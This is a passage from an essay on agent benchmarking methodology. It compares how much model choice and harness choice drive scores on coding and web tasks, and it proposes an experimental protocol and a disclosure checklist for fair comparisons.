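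That seems too strong, because a better model can notice from the next page that a click did nothing, even if the harness hides the error message. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares pairings of models and harnesses on command-line and professional tasks, gives a more moderate account. It found that the model began nearly every repair, but the outcome often depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

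To test their thesis, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools, retried failed calls and gave clearer error messages. The full one also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. All three had a 50-step limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

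| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model won in each harness. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were at most 5.0 points apart. The team reports that the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Both variances include the interaction between harness and model. When the interaction is separated out, as in the invented grid, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

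The choice of models and harnesses made a large ratio likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and built harnesses that ranged from deliberately minimal to elaborate. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. They don't claim that their ratio is universal, and they limit their thesis to models of similar strength.

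The changes in ranking are less certain than the gains from a better harness. The team counts six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a half-point lead, which is one success in 200 attempts. Scores hardly changed between the two runs, so the order may well hold if these tasks are run again, but it could easily be different on another 100 tasks.

Most of the other evidence in the paper also comes from coding. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of one another. These results may not carry over to the web. A coding agent can run tests to see whether its fix worked, but Guo and colleagues point out that many web tasks offer no such check. They think the main difficulty on the web is showing the model the right parts of the page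 and carrying out its actions reliably.

### Ten configurations in two web harnesses

The best web evidence comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tested seven models in both SeeAct, a harness based on screenshots, and Browser-Use, a browser-automation framework. With different reasoning settings, that makes ten configurations. The leaderboard's pages for *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* give these scores on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, in percent:

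| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | −10.3 |
| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | −10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (high) | 36.7 | 39.3 | +2.7 |
| o4-mini (high) | 32.0 | 20.0 | −12.0 |
| o4-mini (low) | 31.7 | 18.3 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | +6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 30.3 | 39.3 | +9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | +10.0 |
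| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 |

Neither harness is better overall, since they average 33.4% and 32.2%. The model accounts for about 53% of the variance in scores, the harness for 1%, and the interaction between them for 46%. Some of that interaction is due to chance, because each model was run only once in each harness, but probably less than a fifth of it. So on these tasks, which harness is better depends on the model.

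The leaderboard team concludes that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's do better in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, and Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The reversal between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to attribute to chance, because each model leads in one harness by about two and a half standard errors. Luck has probably exaggerated this reversal, since it is the clearest among 45 possible pairs, but the two models' scores did move 10 points in opposite directions.

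The three designs can give different answers from the same data. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the possibilities are:

| Comparison | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in SeeAct | 42.3 | 36.7 | GPT-5 by 5.7 |
| Both in Browser-Use | 32.0 | 40.0 | Sonnet by 8.0 |
| Average over the two harnesses | 37.2 | 38.3 | Sonnet by 1.2 |
| Each in its better harness | 42.3 | 40.0 | GPT-5 by 2.3 |

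A buyer would probably choose GPT-5 from the first row alone but Claude from the second. The last two rows are close to a tie. All of these models date from 2025, and the team has stopped adding new ones, so the table is of little use for judging which current models suit which harness.

### WebArena scores by harness

WebArena has a longer record. Guo and colleagues collected published scores for their 2026 survey and grouped them by model:

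| Model | "Model only" | Lowest with a named harness | Highest with a named harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 19.2 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 36.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 51.2 | 71.6 |

A model can't open a web page by itself, so "model only" presumably means a very simple harness. GPT-4's WebArena score rose from 14.9% with that harness to 33.0% with SteP, which is good historical evidence that much of the early progress on the benchmark came from harnesses. Guo and colleagues warn that the published systems also differ in their prompts, retries, search budgets and sometimes training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the harness's effect precisely.

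The survey also lists scores from a single harness, BrowserGym, where models ranged from 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 51.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o scored 31.4% in BrowserGym, about 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. But it scored 54.6% in the search-based WebOperator, so a reader who compared that with Gemini's 51.2% without noticing the different harnesses would rank GPT-4o, the older model, first.

### Fifteen tasks per cell

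In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues published a grid on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They ran three models in all four of the harnesses that come with it, on the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
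| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties with Haiku in the tool-calling harness, ties with Sonnet in Act and comes last in ReAct. The harness accounts for 3.7 times as much variance as the model, but both are small beside the differences between tasks. Fifteen tasks are also too few to establish any of these rankings. When the team repeated Sonnet's tool-calling runs, it completed 13 tasks instead of 11, and no model's best and worst harnesses differ by more than four. The most believable pattern is that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models. (The few-shot row needs extra caution. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* dropped that harness because its airline version included benchmark tasks among its examples.)

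### For and against a fixed harness

The main advantage of a fixed harness is that researchers can attribute differences in scores to the models, at least within that harness. BrowserGym makes this practical for web agents by presenting six benchmarks through the same observations and actions, so an agent written for one can run on the others. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used BrowserGym and its companion software AgentLab, which runs the experiments, to test six models in one harness. On the second level of WorkArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.1% and the next best model, GPT-4o, scored 8.5%, a gap large enough to be strong evidence that the models themselves differ.

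AgentLab also handles several details that could favour one model. On WebArena, it resets the websites before each new agent starts, and it can run tasks in a set order when one might affect another. If a system failure crashes a run, AgentLab relaunches it up to three times. It also records the date and the software and benchmark versions, and a special agent can repeat an old run's actions and show how the prompts have changed since.

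A common interface still leaves researchers with important choices, such as which page format to give the model. AgentLab can also shorten a page to fit a prompt limit, for instance by cutting off the bottom. If researchers set that limit according to each model's context window, two models in the same harness may receive different parts of a page. The suggested step limits can also differ from the original ones. For WorkArena's first level, BrowserGym suggests 30 steps, while the original experiments used 15.

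The main objection to a fixed harness is that it may suit one model better than another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests office work across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of attempts in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses tested. Opus would therefore lead GLM by 13.8 points if every model ran in Claude Code, but trail it by 8.3 points if every model ran in Codex.

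Stronger models don't always depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and ten models on general tasks and found that better models' average scores varied less between harnesses. But the share of tasks they completed in full still depended on the harness, and in *PolyWorkBench* the model that reached the highest score also varied the most.

A fixed, general-purpose harness may also understate what every model can do. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a harness designed for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software.

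Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a fixed harness as one good design, but they don't want the whole field to standardise on one, since that would hide improvements in harnesses. That concern is reasonable for leaderboards, but for comparing two models, a good fixed harness is still the simplest choice, and repeating the comparison in a second harness is a good check.

### For and against recommended harnesses

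Most people use a model inside a finished product, so testing each model in its recommended harness comes closer to what they will get. It also avoids penalising a model for an unfamiliar action format. An operations manager choosing between two browser agents has little reason to care whether the model or the harness makes one better.

The same fact limits what a model developer can learn. When Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied on WebArena-Pro, this showed that two complete agents performed equally well. One of the models could still be better, with a weaker harness cancelling out its advantage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a similar point in response to the objection that nobody uses a model without a harness. They reply that this is true of deployment, but that people read leaderboards as rankings of models.

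The recommended harness for a model isn't always the best one. *Finding the Right Fit* points out that a company designs its harness first for its own product, which may not resemble the user's tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. In physics, Qwen3.8-Max scored 57.2 in Claude Code, another company's harness, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.2 in Codex.

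Researchers who want to run each model in its best harness have to search for that harness, using different tasks from the ones they report. The search should be equally thorough for every model. If a team spends a month tuning a harness for its own model and an afternoon tuning one for a rival's, the difference in scores mostly reflects the difference in tuning effort.

### A protocol for two models

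Suppose researchers want to know whether model A or model B is better at web tasks, and whether the answer depends on the test conditions. They choose 300 tasks on self-hosted sites, two page formats (accessibility tree and HTML), three step limits (15, 30 and 100) and two scorers (a rule-based checker and a model judge). They repeat each run three times.

Testing every combination separately would take a very large number of runs, but most of them are unnecessary:

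| Approach | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A new run for every combination | 2 models × 2 formats × 3 limits × 2 scorers × 300 tasks × 3 repeats | 21,600 |
| Both scorers grade each stored run | 2 × 2 × 3 × 300 × 3 | 10,800 |
| One 100-step run also supplies the results for 15 and 30 steps | 2 × 2 × 300 × 3 | 3,600 |

Two scorers can grade the same stored trajectory if it includes everything both need, such as screenshots, the final answer and a record of changes to the site. Grading the same behaviour also makes the comparison between the scorers more precise.

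The shortcut in the third row saves $7,200 at an assumed $1 per run, but it works only if the agents aren't told their limits. If they are, the researchers need all 10,800 runs.

The experiment could then go like this:

1. Fix the model versions, the harness and the prompts. Both page formats should let the agent act by element id, so that switching formats doesn't change the actions too. Use separate practice tasks to look for faults, such as clicks that land in the wrong place, and spend equal effort on each model.
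2. Before the first real run, write down the main comparison. Here it is A's score minus B's, averaged over both formats, with 100 steps and the checker's verdicts. Also set the number of repeats and the rule for excluding a broken task, which must remove it for both models.
3. Alternate the models on each task and reset the sites between runs. Repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure, and apply the same rule to both models.
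4. Grade every trajectory with both scorers. Have people review a random sample of passes and failures from each model, without knowing which model or setting produced them.
5. For each task, average A's six runs and B's six runs, then subtract. Calculate the confidence interval from these paired differences, grouping tasks that share a template.
6. Report the main result and all 12 gaps between the models, one for each combination of format, limit and scorer, including the ones that go against it.

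Under the same assumptions as the earlier table of detectable gaps, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of about 6 points in the main comparison. Grouping by template would raise that 6-point figure somewhat. A change in the gap from one page format to the other would have to be at least 7 or 8 points to be detected. The design would easily detect the 19-point swing between trees and HTML on WorkArena, but probably not a 3-point swing.

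This protocol tests only one harness, with two page formats. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two meaningfully different harnesses. Adding a second complete harness, with its own prompts and error handling, would double the total to 7,200 runs. If a team can't do that many runs and mainly wants to know whether the ranking depends on the harness, it would do better to drop the HTML runs from both harnesses than to reduce the number of tasks.

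### What to disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that covers seven parts of the harness, from its tools and memory to its permissions. For a comparison of web agents, a useful list would also include the model, the tasks and the scoring:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Harness | Name, version, code and full prompts |
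| Observations | Page format, how the harness shortens long pages and how many earlier pages it keeps |
| Actions | Available actions, ids or coordinates, and the error messages the model receives |
| Limits | What counts as a step, the step and time limits, and whether the agent knows them |
| Extra help | Memory, written guides, hints about particular sites, extra model calls and human intervention |
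| Tasks | Task list and version, removed tasks, how the sites were reset and the agent's location |
| Scoring | Checker version, judge model and prompt, and any human corrections |
| Resources | Input and output tokens, cost and time, including failed attempts |
| Analysis | Number of runs, every setting tried, the planned main comparison and results for each task |

The model's name and version may not be enough to identify it, because a provider can change what it serves under the same name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Together AI, which hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the name developers use to call it. Evaluations from before and after the switch would appear to test the same model.

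Raw token records also matter because reported costs can be wrong. In October 2026, the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page added a warning that its software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the costs of the affected models. The ninefold cost difference between Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and GPT-5 in SeeAct could therefore be as small as about 4.6 times or as large as about 18 times, depending on which of the two the error affected. The team hasn't yet recalculated the figures, but others can do so from the trajectories it has published.
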